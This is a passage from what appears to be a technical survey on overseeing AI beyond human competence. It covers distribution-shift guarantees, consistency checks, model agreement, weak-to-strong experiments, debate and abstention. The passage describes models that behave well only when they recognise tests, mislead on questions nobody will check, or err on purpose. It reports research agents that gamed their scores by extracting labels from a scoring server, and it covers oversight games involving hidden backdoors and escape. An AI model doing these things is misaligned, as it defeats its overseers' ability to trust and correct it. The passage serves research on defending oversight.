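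- *Soundness*: with probability at least 1 − δ, it does not accept with a rule whose target error is above a promised limit. The limit is ε if some rule in H is right everywhere in both regimes, and otherwise ε plus a multiple of λ.
- *Completeness*: if the inputs have the same distribution in both regimes, it accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

Without completeness, a learner could satisfy soundness by always rejecting. Soundness limits how often the learner accepts a bad rule, but the share of accepted rules that are bad can be much higher. If δ is 1% and the learner accepts only 2% of the time, half of its acceptances could be wrong.

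Their most general test compares *moments*, which are averages of products of features. For features x₁ and x₂, the moments of degree two or less are the averages of x₁, x₂, x₁², x₂² and x₁x₂.

1. Estimate all the moments of the target inputs up to a chosen degree.
2. Reject if any of them is far from the corresponding source moment.
3. Otherwise, accept and fit a polynomial to the labelled source data.
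4. Use the sign of the polynomial, positive or negative, as the label.

The test works because the squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. Suppose two polynomials in one feature differ by x − 1. Their average squared difference is then

average of x² − 2 · (average of x) + 1

If x averages 1 and x² averages 1.01 on the source, the mean squared difference between the polynomials x and 1 is 0.01. It is also 0.01 on any target with the same two averages, however different the inputs are in other ways. More generally, polynomials that nearly agree on the source also nearly agree on the target if the averages that determine their mean squared difference are the same on both.

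The correct rule usually isn't a polynomial, so Klivans and colleagues require that each rule in H lie everywhere between two polynomials whose average squared gap is small on the source. When the source and target moments match, the gap is small on the target too, so the correct rule can't differ much from the fitted polynomial there.

The method has an efficient version for several simple classes, such as decision trees, when the source inputs follow a known and convenient distribution. It assumes nothing about the target inputs. But even with 100 features, there are about 4.6 million moments up to degree four. Some classes have no efficient test. If H contains every rule on k yes-or-no features in which switching a "no" to a "yes" never changes the label from 1 to 0, any such learner needs at least 2^(0.04k) source or target examples when k is large. For 1,000 features, that is about a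 trillion examples.

### Why the joint error remains

The guaranteed limit on target error includes 32λ for the general moment test, so a λ of 2% allows a target error of 64%. Better methods can reduce the multiple, but Klivans and colleagues proved that none can remove λ. A simplified version of their proof compares two cases in which the source labels follow a rule g in H and the inputs have the same distribution in the source and target regimes.

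1. In the first case, the target labels also follow g. Then λ is 0, so the learner must usually accept and supply a rule with an error of at most ε.
2. In the second case, every target label is the opposite of what g gives. The learner sees exactly the same data, so it usually accepts and supplies the same kind of rule.
3. That rule agrees with g on all but a share ε of inputs, so its target error is now at least 1 − ε.
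4. Every rule is wrong about each input in exactly one of the two regimes, so λ is 1.

The target error is therefore at least λ − ε. The argument also works if only some labels are reversed. Reversing them on 20% of inputs makes λ 20%, and with ε = 1% the target error is at least 19%.

Klivans and colleagues call this construction contrived, and few real tasks reverse every label. A partial reversal is easier to imagine in oversight. For example, citations might be a good sign on familiar topics but a bad one on unfamiliar topics.

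An assessor can therefore test whether the inputs of the two regimes are alike, but not whether their labels agree. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, separates the two parts exactly. For a rule h, let S be the largest value, over all rules f in H, of

(share of target inputs on which h and f disagree) − (source error of f)

Both terms can be estimated from the data at hand. Now let f be the rule that achieves λ. The target error of h is at most the share of target inputs on which h and f disagree plus the target error of f, which gives

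errP(h) ≤ S + λ

Stavropoulos also shows how to train a rule so that S is little more than the distance between the regimes. In the earlier example, the source error was 3%, the distance 5% and λ 2%. If the distance stayed the same, this training would improve the guarantee from 10% to about 7%, though the 2% for λ would still be somebody's judgement.

### Neural networks and partial differences

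*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to neural networks that predict numbers. The learners can handle networks of any fixed depth, as long as extreme source inputs are rare enough. The guarantee still contains λ, now measured by squared error. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also prove that the target labels must satisfy a separate condition, because a few enormous correct values could make the error arbitrarily large. For networks with one hidden layer of a common type, and suitably bounded source inputs, the running time is practical in theory. These networks are far simpler than current language models, for which nobody has a comparable guarantee.

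Oversight has a further difficulty, because completeness promises acceptance only when the two regimes have the same inputs. People define the target regime by the fact that its questions are harder, so a good test will often reject it. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives tests that must also accept when the regimes differ by a small amount θ. For one such test, the error limit is

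λ + (lowest source error of any rule in H) + 4√θ + ε

With θ = 1%, the third term alone is 40 percentage points. To reduce it to 4 points, θ has to be 0.01%.

A learner could also reject single questions and answer the rest. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved that rejecting single questions is computationally no harder than rejecting whole targets if the test must work for every source distribution. Under a common conjecture about hard problems, no efficient test of either kind works for every source distribution, even when H contains only straight-line separators. They avoided this limit for separators by letting the learner choose source inputs for labelling before it sees the target. An oversight team can do the same as long as reviewers can judge the questions the learner picks.

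### Consistency checks

Even if nobody can tell whether an answer is right, people can sometimes tell that two answers can't both be right. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turn this into a general method by finding questions whose correct answers must satisfy a known relation, and checking whether the AI's answers satisfy it. For example, a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage.

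"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" reports tests of Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. It scores a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If a player has only one legal move, making that move shouldn't change the score. In 400,000 such positions, the score changed by more than 0.05 in 6.3% and by more than 0.5 in about 0.01%. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns shouldn't change the score either, but the score changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of 200,000 positions. A targeted search for failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling.

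A failed consistency check proves that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. It also gives a lower limit on the error rate. Suppose an AI judge considers 1,000 claims and, separately, their 1,000 negations. If it approves both in 80 pairs, it has made at least 80 mistakes in 2,000 verdicts, so its error rate on this sample is at least 4%. This limit requires no assumption about the target regime except that a claim and its negation cannot both be true.

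Passing a consistency check puts no corresponding upper limit on a judge's errors. As with contrast-consistent search, a judge that gets everything wrong can be perfectly consistent. More realistically, a judge that follows one mistaken theory throughout may be more consistent than one that is usually right but sometimes careless. In a medical case study, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that models that applied concepts more consistently were more vulnerable to clinician-confirmed mistakes, even after accounting for their benchmark scores.

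Still, consistency can be evidence of accuracy. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) measured how much a trader could earn by betting on the contradictions in a model's forecasts. Among the forecasters they tested, those with fewer contradictions tended to be more accurate. The correlation exceeded 0.9 for some checks, but others were of little use. When the researchers adjusted a forecaster's answers to remove contradictions, it improved on the checks they had optimised for, but not on other checks or in accuracy. An assessor should therefore keep some checks hidden from developers.

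### Repeated answers

An easier check is to ask a model the same question many times or in different words. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tried this with GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, using financial questions, mostly from professional exams. They varied the wording, the order of the options and the language, among other things, and measured how often the answer stayed the same.

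| Consistency of the answers | Share of cases | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High (at least 0.8) | 90% | 6% |
| Low | 10% | 34% |

Low consistency was a good warning sign, but 60% of all mistakes were in the high-consistency group. In most of those cases, the model gave the same wrong answer every time, so asking more times would not have helped.

A model can also be highly consistent and still often be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that on difficult science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and it was wrong in 48% of those cases. GPT-4.1 is an old model and current ones score far better on such questions, but by definition nobody knows how well a model scores on target questions.

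### Agreement between models

Assessors can also put the question to a second model. Agreement is less reassuring the more mistakes the models share. If two AI judges are each wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions, they will both be wrong on 1% of questions if their errors are independent, and on 10% if they make the same errors.

| Questions both get wrong | How often they agree | Error rate when they agree |
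|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent mistakes) | 82% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 90% | 5.6% |
| 10% (all mistakes shared) | 100% | 10% |

As the judges share more mistakes, they agree more often, and their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. The agreement rate alone doesn't show how accurate they are, since two judges that agree 90% of the time may each be right about 90% of the time for different reasons, or both be wrong on most questions. Disagreement is more informative because it sets a minimum error rate. If two judges disagree on 12% of yes-or-no questions, one of them is wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 6%.

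Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models agree on a question, in this sense, when both are right or both are wrong. Two judges with 90% accuracy would be expected to agree on 82% of questions if their mistakes were independent. If they agree on 94%, the measure is (0.94 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.67, where 0 means independent mistakes and 1 means identical ones. The full version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes the models' probabilities into account. The calculation requires each model's accuracy, which has to be assumed for target questions.

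One study found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. It also found that AI judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after accounting for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found more shared mistakes among accurate models, and among models from the same developer or with the same basic design.

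Choosing models from different developers doesn't remove the problem. In the financial tests, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had 159 consistent mistakes on the same items, about 3.5 times as many as Zhang and colleagues would expect if the models failed independently. Some of this may come from the questions, since a tempting wrong option attracts every model, so *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares each pair's answers with other models' answers to the same question. This helps explain the shared mistakes but doesn't make a tempting wrong answer any less dangerous.

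Agreement between two models is weakest as evidence of accuracy when they are copies of one model. One method estimates a model's error rate from how often it disagrees with a second model trained in the same way. When Lu and colleagues tried it on models that had started from the same pretrained weights, it systematically underestimated the error. On one set of images, its estimates were off by an average of 34 percentage points.

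### Answers that arrive later

Some missing labels become available later. If an AI predicts next year's inflation, anyone can check the forecast a year later. Such labels come from the target regime, so they can show that λ is large. Paleka and colleagues have prepared 3,000 consistency checks on forecasts that come due in 2028, so that researchers can later compare the forecasts with what happened.

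These labels cover only the questions that time resolves. An AI may forecast inflation well and still be wrong about whether a new training method is safe, and nothing that happens next year will settle the second question. Testing the AI on past events is quicker than waiting for new ones, but its training data may include those events. Past events are also a poor guide to new kinds of question. Paleka and colleagues point out that before 2020 there were few suitable past results for questions about pandemics.

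Decisions can also determine which answers become available. Fluri and colleagues note that nobody can check a prediction that a suspect will reoffend if the suspect is in jail. Similarly, if an AI judge reviews 100 systems, approves 70 and blocks 30, the developers learn something about the 70 from how they behave in use, but never find out whether the 30 were safe. If none of the 70 causes a serious accident, and any accident would already have come to light, the developers can be 95% confident that the rate of serious accidents among such systems is below about 4%, but a 4% rate of catastrophic failure would be far too high.

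### What remains assumed

The table also includes two checks from earlier sections, the comparison of reviewers' habits and the test of whether a student treats paraphrases alike.

| Assumption | Available test | What passing shows | What remains assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs of the two regimes are alike | Comparing moments, or training a classifier to separate the regimes | The test found no difference in the chosen features | The features include everything that affects the answer |
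| One rule in H is right in both regimes (small λ) | None without target labels | Nothing | The whole assumption |
| Confidence tracks accuracy | Comparing the two on source questions | It does so there | It also does so on target questions |
| Reviewers judge well in both regimes | Comparing which features predict their approval | Their habits have not visibly changed | The same habits still lead to correct verdicts |
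| Similar questions have the same answer | Checking that the AI answers paraphrases alike | The AI treats them alike | Their correct answers really are the same |
| The AI's target answers are mostly right | Consistency checks | The checks found no contradiction | The consistent answers are true |
| Two judges make independent mistakes | Comparing their mistakes on source questions | They do so there | They also do so on target questions |
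| Success on questions that time resolves carries over to the rest | Waiting for some of the answers | The AI was right on those questions | The unresolved questions are similar |

In every row, the tests leave some claim about target labels unchecked. An assessor can still use them to decide which schemes to drop, because failing any test is evidence against an assumption, and a contradiction proves there is a mistake.

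### Models that recognise tests

Current models can often tell tests from real use, as Li and colleagues found. This matters to different degrees for different tests.

Comparing inputs is fairly safe if people wrote the questions, because the model can't change them. It is less safe if the inputs are the model's own answers, because the model could write familiar-looking arguments during the comparison and different ones afterwards, which would make the regimes seem more alike than they are. The assessor should therefore take the target sample from real use.

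Estimates based on confidence are easier to manipulate, since a model that detects a test could output whatever confidence level makes it look reliable. Measuring confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to its answers makes this harder, but training can change those probabilities too.

A model can pass a consistency check by noticing that two questions are related and adjusting its second answer to fit the first. Asking the questions in separate sessions prevents this, as long as the model can't recall or predict its other answer. Separate sessions don't expose a model that follows a fixed false account, because its answers agree anyway. Contradictions are good evidence of error even if the model recognises the test, but they are weaker evidence that it can't answer correctly, because it might be making mistakes on purpose.

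Agreement between models has a more serious form of the same weakness. If two models behave well whenever they recognise a test, they will agree in tests and may both misbehave elsewhere. Two copies that have learned the same rule for when to mislead will give matching answers without communicating, so a developer that uses one copy to check the other will see nothing wrong.

Delayed answers are the hardest to game, because they concern real questions and come from later events rather than from a tester. But a model may be able to predict which questions will later be resolved. It could then forecast next month's events honestly and mislead people about matters that nobody will ever check. An assessor can make this harder by recording the model's answers to many questions that seem unlikely to be resolved, then waiting for an unexpected discovery or accident to settle a few of them.

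## What experiments with stand-ins for the superhuman regime show

Nobody can grade a scheme on questions beyond human competence, so researchers use questions they can grade as stand-ins. In these *stand-in experiments*, the experimenters know the correct answers but the overseer does not.

1. Choose questions whose answers the experimenters know.
2. Pick an overseer who lacks the skill, knowledge or time to answer them reliably.
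3. Let the overseer apply the scheme to a more capable AI without seeing the correct answers.
4. Compare the outcome with the correct answers.

*Sandwiching*, which Cotra proposed in 2021 and Bowman and colleagues developed further, tests an oversight scheme on an AI whose ability lies between that of its human overseers and that of experts. For example, a language model may have absorbed more medical research than any doctor, along with a lot of outdated research and misinformation. People without medical training try to get reliable advice from it without asking a doctor or looking anything up. Once they are satisfied, doctors grade the advice. If the doctors find mistakes, the researchers revise the scheme and start again. The aim is a scheme that works at the first attempt, because nobody will be able to grade its results on questions beyond human competence.

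Bowman and colleagues simplified this design in an experiment where people answered questions with the help of an unreliable AI assistant. Participants could talk to the assistant but not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts.

Other researchers use a weak AI model in place of people. This is cheaper, and they can widen or narrow the gap by choosing different models. But a weak model's mistakes may be unlike a person's.

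### Weak teachers and strong students

Burns and colleagues introduced weak-to-strong experiments in 2023. In one of their set-ups, the teacher is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the student is a much stronger vision model. When Jeon and colleagues followed the same approach, AlexNet classified 54.9% of the images correctly. The student learned only from AlexNet's labels and reached 66.8%, while a student trained on correct labels reached 74.5%. The performance gap recovered (PGR) was therefore

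(66.8 − 54.9) / (74.5 − 54.9) ≈ 0.61

This result is encouraging, since nearly half of the teacher's answers were wrong. But AlexNet was labelling the kind of image it had been trained on. Jeon and colleagues also had it label images corrupted in one of 19 ways. For 11 of the 19 corruptions, the student was less accurate than its teacher.

They also tested more natural shifts and their remedy, which lets the student weight several weak teachers. The table shows accuracy with three teachers.

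| New material | One weak teacher | Ordinary student | Student with the remedy | Student with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photographs from other cameras | 43.8% | 46.8% | 52.8% | 94.8% |
| Medical images from another hospital | 66.9% | 67.8% | 73.7% | 97.9% |
| Satellite images from another period | 26.2% | 25.7% | 29.5% | 59.7% |
| Product reviews by other reviewers | 68.2% | 68.6% | 71.1% | 72.2% |
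| Medical exam from another country | 25.7% | 27.6% | 27.7% | 36.4% |

The remedy helps in every row, but on images most of the gap remains. Jeon and colleagues report relative gains in PGR over the best alternative of 55% for images, 57% for text and 33% for learning people's preferences. For images, average PGR rose from about 0.10 to 0.16. On the product reviews, the remedy recovered three quarters of the gap, but the gap was only four percentage points.

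The remedy works by finding the better teachers. Unfamiliar material helps because it makes the teachers' accuracy vary more. In the main experiments, the teachers differed only in their random starting points, and Jeon and colleagues doubt that this variation captures the diversity of human reviewers.

### AI agents that search for better methods

By 2026, AI agents were doing this research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 try to raise PGR. The teacher and student were two small open models, and their task was to predict which of two chat responses is better. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days and cost about $18,000.

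The methods did not always transfer. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) tested the two best methods on new subjects. The best had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second-best had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made results on code worse. When the team tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect they drew out the model's own judgements too crudely, and they tried only one method.

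The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem:

- On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it had the student choose that answer and ignored the teacher.
- On code, agents ran the programs against tests and read off which ones worked.
- Some agents extracted correct labels from the scoring server. They changed a single prediction, resubmitted the whole set and checked whether the score rose.

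Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks. They detected and disqualified the entries that used them, but a separate test set would not always have exposed these entries. On mathematics and code, methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on test questions chosen to differ from the training questions.

Even the honest methods depended on correct answers, because the agents could submit as often as they liked and see their PGR each time. The experiment shows that agents can quickly find a good method when someone can score it. In the target regime nobody can, so a team would have to develop the method on questions with known answers and hope that it transfers. The same applies to *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), in which newer agents reduced ten measurable faults, such as deception and flattery.

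### From easy questions to hard ones

Easy-to-hard generalisation has produced conflicting results, partly because researchers disagree about what counts as hard. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, let AI models decide. They collected the answers of more than 4,000 models to each of six sets of questions on science, mathematics and reasoning. They then used *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together:

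probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty, and a 73% chance when its ability is one unit higher.

Kordi and colleagues sorted each set into ten equal bins from easiest to hardest. They trained seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on one bin at a time and tested them on the other nine. They compared each result with the same model's accuracy before this training.

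Training helped most on bins next to the training bin, and the benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew. With large gaps, accuracy sometimes fell below its level before training. On a broad set of exam questions, for example, a model trained on the easiest bin did well on neighbouring bins but quickly got worse from about the middle of the range upwards. Transfer from hard to easy was also unreliable. Transfer varied between subjects, with almost none on school science and a moderate amount on school mathematics for one family of models but not the other.

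Earlier studies were more hopeful, as Kordi and colleagues describe them. Hase and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on easy questions did almost as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. Sun and colleagues (2024) found that reward models trained on easy problems could do well on harder ones, although models fine-tuned on easy problems did not necessarily do so.

| | Hase and colleagues | Sun and colleagues | Kordi and colleagues |
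|---|---|---|---|
| Who judged difficulty | People and models | People | Thousands of models |
| Training | Fine-tuning, examples in the prompt, simple classifiers on activations | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning |
| Main finding | Easy data nearly as good as hard data | Easy data can beat using all the data | Transfer weakens as the gap grows |

Kordi and colleagues also used ten levels of difficulty, where earlier work typically used two or three, so they could test much larger gaps in difficulty. Hase and colleagues had already observed that the benefit may decline when the gap is large enough, so the two sets of results conflict less than their main conclusions suggest.

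The choice of judge may matter most, because difficulty for humans barely matches difficulty for models. Kordi and colleagues compared their model-based difficulty ratings with school grade, experts' ratings, question and answer length, and the number of reasoning steps. Most correlations were close to zero. The highest was 0.56, for answer length on one set of mathematics problems, but the correlation for answer length was −0.28 on the exam questions. For the number of reasoning steps, it was 0.49 on one mathematics set and −0.08 on another.

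This weakens the more hopeful results as evidence about oversight. If people sort the questions, the "hard" group may contain many that models find easy, so a model that succeeds on it may not have generalized very far. But oversight does not sort questions by model difficulty either, because reviewers label whatever people can judge, which will include some questions that models find very hard. The resulting training set covers a range of model difficulties, whereas Kordi and colleagues trained only on single difficulty bins, some with about a hundred questions or fewer. Their results are a good reason to distrust training on uniformly easy material, but they don't show how well a mixed set would work.

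### Methods that use no labels

Unsupervised elicitation has had its most striking success on a task where a model outperforms people. In their earlier paper on internal coherence maximisation, Wen and colleagues used pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which the man had written. The correct answers came from the bloggers' own reports of their gender. Five human annotators were right about 60% of the time. A model trained on labels it had produced by this method was right 80% of the time, as often as when it was trained on the correct labels. Training on human labels did not bring out the model's full ability.

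The method also matched training on correct labels for judging school mathematics and common misconceptions. To test it at commercial scale, the researchers used it to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. This assistant scored about the same on average as one trained using human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety but lower scores on mathematics and code. The scores came from a reward model in Anthropic's production system, so the comparison measures agreement with that system.

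These successes all involve concepts that the model already represents prominently, unlike the arbitrary preference for poems about the sun, where the method did no better than guessing. A concept such as "this safety argument omits an important risk" is somewhere between the two, and nobody knows which it is closer to.

Canavan and colleagues tested what happens when something else is more prominent than truth. They gave models pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and added a misleading cue to one of the two at random. The methods they tested included training on easy labelled questions and several that used no labels. When the prompt mentioned that a professor favoured the cued solution's answer, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation lowered most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense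 by less than 2.

The results were worse on real political statements, which had unrelated ratings for factual accuracy and political leaning. Every method followed political leaning when the researchers asked for it, but nearly every method still followed it more closely than factual accuracy when they asked for accuracy. The prompt was clear, but the methods found whatever was most salient. An AI that reviews safety research might similarly sort papers by whether they sound cautious.

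Canavan and colleagues also tested unbalanced data, which is common when failures are rare. Models had to rank harmless sequences of computer commands above malicious ones, with a score of 0.5 being chance and 1 perfect. When 99% or all of the unlabelled training examples were harmless, only one method scored above 0.75. It was trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, not on commands, so the imbalance could not affect it. It scored 0.87 with a large model but 0.67 with a small one. This is good transfer from a very easy task, but the drop with the smaller model suggests that it depends on the model's existing knowledge.

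On the mixture of mathematics and political value judgements described earlier, some methods ranked right solutions above wrong ones more than 80% of the time but were overconfident about the value judgements. The researchers measured this overconfidence by calculating how much of the total variation in truth scores came from mathematics. This share is 50% if a method treats both kinds of statement alike and approaches 100% if it gives all the value judgements middling scores. The share was below 60% for every method.

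Two possible improvements sometimes beat the existing methods, but neither was reliable across the tests. The first combines many simple classifiers, each using a different direction in the model's activations, in the hope that some track truth. Some of these ensembles were the only methods to track factual accuracy more closely than political leaning on the political statements. The second trains on labelled easy questions and unlabelled hard ones together, so that the labels can rule out the wrong concept. Larger models or other methods may do better, since the tests of misleading cues used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and none of the tests covered weak-to-strong training.

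### People with AI assistants

Bowman and colleagues found that people working with an assistant did better than either the people or the assistant did alone. Recchia and colleagues found the opposite, using questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban that most participants could not answer from their own knowledge.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People before talking to the assistant | 55% |
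| People after talking to the assistant | 71% |
| The assistant's own first answer | 75% |

Each of the 192 participants answered four questions, and the assistant's first answer was wrong on exactly one of the four. Participants ended up right on 72 of the 192 questions it had got wrong, but the overall accuracy implies that they were also wrong on about 100 of the 576 it had answered correctly. They therefore lost more correct answers by doubting the assistant when it was right than they gained by correcting its mistakes.

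The 72 successes also offer limited reassurance. In 20 of them, the assistant gave the correct answer during the conversation. In 40, participants caught it contradicting itself or pieced together the answer from several replies. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that deceives competently or is consistently wrong.

More time and better tools did not solve the problem. In the second study, 106 people answered 48 questions each and spent about 20 minutes per question on online research. Half also received AI-written suggestions about what to check. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 74% for the other half and 75% for the AI's answers.

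These results are consistent with a review of 106 experiments that Recchia and colleagues cite. In that review, people working with AI usually did better than either alone when the people were more capable, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more capable. Oversight beyond human competence is by definition the second case. An overseer less accurate than the AI can still be useful, since catching a few dangerous mistakes may be worth many false alarms. But a team that used the overseers' verdicts from this experiment as training labels would have been training on labels less accurate than the AI's own answers.

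### Debate and the capability gap

Researchers often compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer. Recchia and colleagues summarise two studies from 2024. In the first, Khan and colleagues assigned the consultant the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise. Stronger consultants persuaded judges more often, which made the judges less accurate. In the second, Kenton and colleagues used weak AI models as judges and let the AI choose which answer to defend. Debate had no consistent overall advantage. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy when the AI had chosen the wrong answer, but worse when it had chosen the right one.

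Debate therefore seems to make judges more sceptical in general. This helps if the AI is often wrong or its mistakes are very harmful, but it can reduce accuracy when the AI is usually right.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how success changes as the overseer falls further behind. They had AI models play four games, in each of which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to prevent this. They rated each model separately in the two roles with the Elo system from chess, where

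chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent has a 50% chance of winning. If the opponent's rating in the game is 400 points higher, the overseer's chance is about 9%.

The researchers measured each model's general ability separately from its game ratings, using its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They fitted lines relating skill in each role to general ability, and used them to estimate the success of *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. The table gives their estimates for a 400-point gap in general ability, with the best number of steps for each game.

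| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right side after three rounds of argument | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the one secret enemy in a group of six | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated scenario | 9.4% |

The figure for debate looks much better than the others, but a judge who tosses a coin is right 50% of the time. All four estimates fall further as the gap grows. Adding steps makes each gap smaller, but every step has to succeed.

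For debate, the slopes are more encouraging than the final estimate. On most of the question sets, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at winning. In backdoor code, more capable attackers won more often because more of their backdoors worked; the working ones were no harder to spot. Engels and colleagues conclude that designers should look for tasks that favour the overseer and on which extra intelligence helps the overseer more than the opponent.

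These results come from models that were instructed to deceive. Training a model to win might make it much more effective, and two debaters might cooperate to mislead the judge. The estimates also assume that the trend lines continue beyond the models tested and that failures at different steps are unrelated. They are better evidence that success depends heavily on the task than for any particular probability that oversight would succeed at a real capability gap.

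### The second transfer problem

Each stand-in experiment gives a labelled example of whether an oversight scheme works. Overseers want to know whether the scheme will work on questions beyond human competence, where there are no labels. They therefore face the original problem again of generalizing from labelled cases to unlabelled ones, this time about the scheme itself.

As before, two rules can fit all the evidence. Under g, the scheme works whenever the AI is more capable than its overseer. Under g′, it works only while somebody already knows how to tell right answers from wrong ones. Every success in a stand-in experiment fits both rules, because the experimenters always had the correct answers. The superhuman regime differs from the stand-ins in several ways that might make g′ the better description.

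| | Stand-in experiments | Real target questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | People know them, and similar ones appear in the text models learn from | Perhaps nobody has ever written them down |
| Overseer's mistakes | Those of a small model or a non-expert | Those that the best experts share |
| Deception by the AI | Absent, or on instruction | Possibly for the AI's own aims |
| Revision of the scheme | After comparison with correct answers | Without any such comparison |

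The second row matters most for weak-to-strong results, because a large model may find human mistakes easier to imitate than a small model's. The AI's own mistakes may also change. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents doing safety research to make mistakes unlike those of human researchers, so experience catching human mistakes, or those of today's models, may be a poor guide.

The last row can inflate results even when nobody cheats. If researchers try 20 useless variations of a scheme, each with a 5% chance of looking significantly better by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. To guard against this, researchers usually fix the scheme in advance and test it once on new questions. This makes the result more trustworthy for that kind of question, but they usually test only a few kinds. A scheme that succeeds on ten out of ten independently chosen stand-in tasks could still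 fail on up to about 26% of such tasks, at 95% confidence, and the real target tasks may differ from the stand-ins.

Failures are more informative, though not conclusive. If a scheme misleads its overseer about school mathematics, that failure needs a good explanation before anyone relies on the scheme in a safety argument. But some methods need a capable model. On one test, internal coherence maximisation did moderately worse than correct labels with a small model and about as well with a larger one. Wen and colleagues also found that research directions involving reinforcement learning mostly failed on their small models but might work on larger ones.

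Researchers can shorten the second transfer by testing each scheme at several gaps, as Kordi and Engels and their colleagues did. If the success rate falls from 95% to 85% to 70% as the gap widens, that is a warning they would miss by testing only at the smallest gap. A steady rate is better evidence, but extending it to the real gap still assumes that nothing changes beyond the widest gap tested.

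Experimenters can also look for questions on which AI already surpasses every expert but the answer is known by other means, and machine-checked mathematics now provides some. An experimenter could give reviewers informal arguments for several statements that no mathematician can settle unaided, withhold the Lean proofs that show which statements are true, and see whether a scheme sorts them correctly. The gap in ability would be real, but the experimenter would still have to assume that a scheme that works on mathematics, where every statement has a precise meaning, also works on safety arguments, where many statements do not.

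## What to do where an assumption fails

An assessor who finds that overlap fails, or that reviewers no longer judge correctly, can try one of several remedies instead of abandoning the oversight scheme. Each remedy has a drawback and replaces the failed assumption with a new one that deserves as much suspicion.

### Abstaining on unfamiliar questions

The most cautious remedy is *abstention*, declining to answer, or to rely on an answer, where no guarantee holds. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) proved in *Beyond Perturbations* that a learner allowed to abstain can keep its target error low for any source and target, even without overlap. Their algorithm, Rejectron, uses labelled source examples and an equal number of unlabelled target inputs.

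1. Train a rule h on the labelled source data.
2. Search H for another rule that agrees with h on every source example but disagrees with it on as many target inputs as possible.
3. If the two disagree on more than a share ε of the target inputs, abstain wherever they disagree, then repeat step 2 on the remaining inputs.
4. Stop when no such rule is left.

The algorithm searches for candidates for g′ and abstains on the questions where they disagree with h. This works because the correct rule is in H and fits the source data. If h were still wrong on more than a share ε of the target inputs, the correct rule would be a candidate in step 2, so the algorithm would not have stopped.

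For a class of VC dimension v and n examples of each kind, the learner gives wrong answers to at most 2ε of target questions and abstains on at most ε of source questions, with probability at least 1 − δ, where

ε = √(8v · ln(2n) / n) + 8 · ln(16/δ) / n

With v = 10, δ = 5% and a million examples of each kind, ε is about 3.4%, so at most 6.8% of target questions get a wrong answer.

The theorem limits abstention only on the source. If the weight ratio is at least C, the learner abstains on at most ε/C of target questions, which is 34% for C = 0.1. Without overlap there is no limit, and in an entirely new target regime the learner may have to abstain on nearly every question.

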